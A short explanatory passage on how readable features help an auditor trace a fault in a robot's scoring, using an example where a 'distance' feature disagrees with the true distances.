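Readable features can help an auditor locate a fault after comparing choices or measuring distances has revealed it. When the robot prefers (4, 4) to (3, 1), the auditor can look up the feature values behind the two scores. The "distance" feature is 6 at (4, 4) and 3.5 at (3, 1), although the actual distances are 4 and 3.
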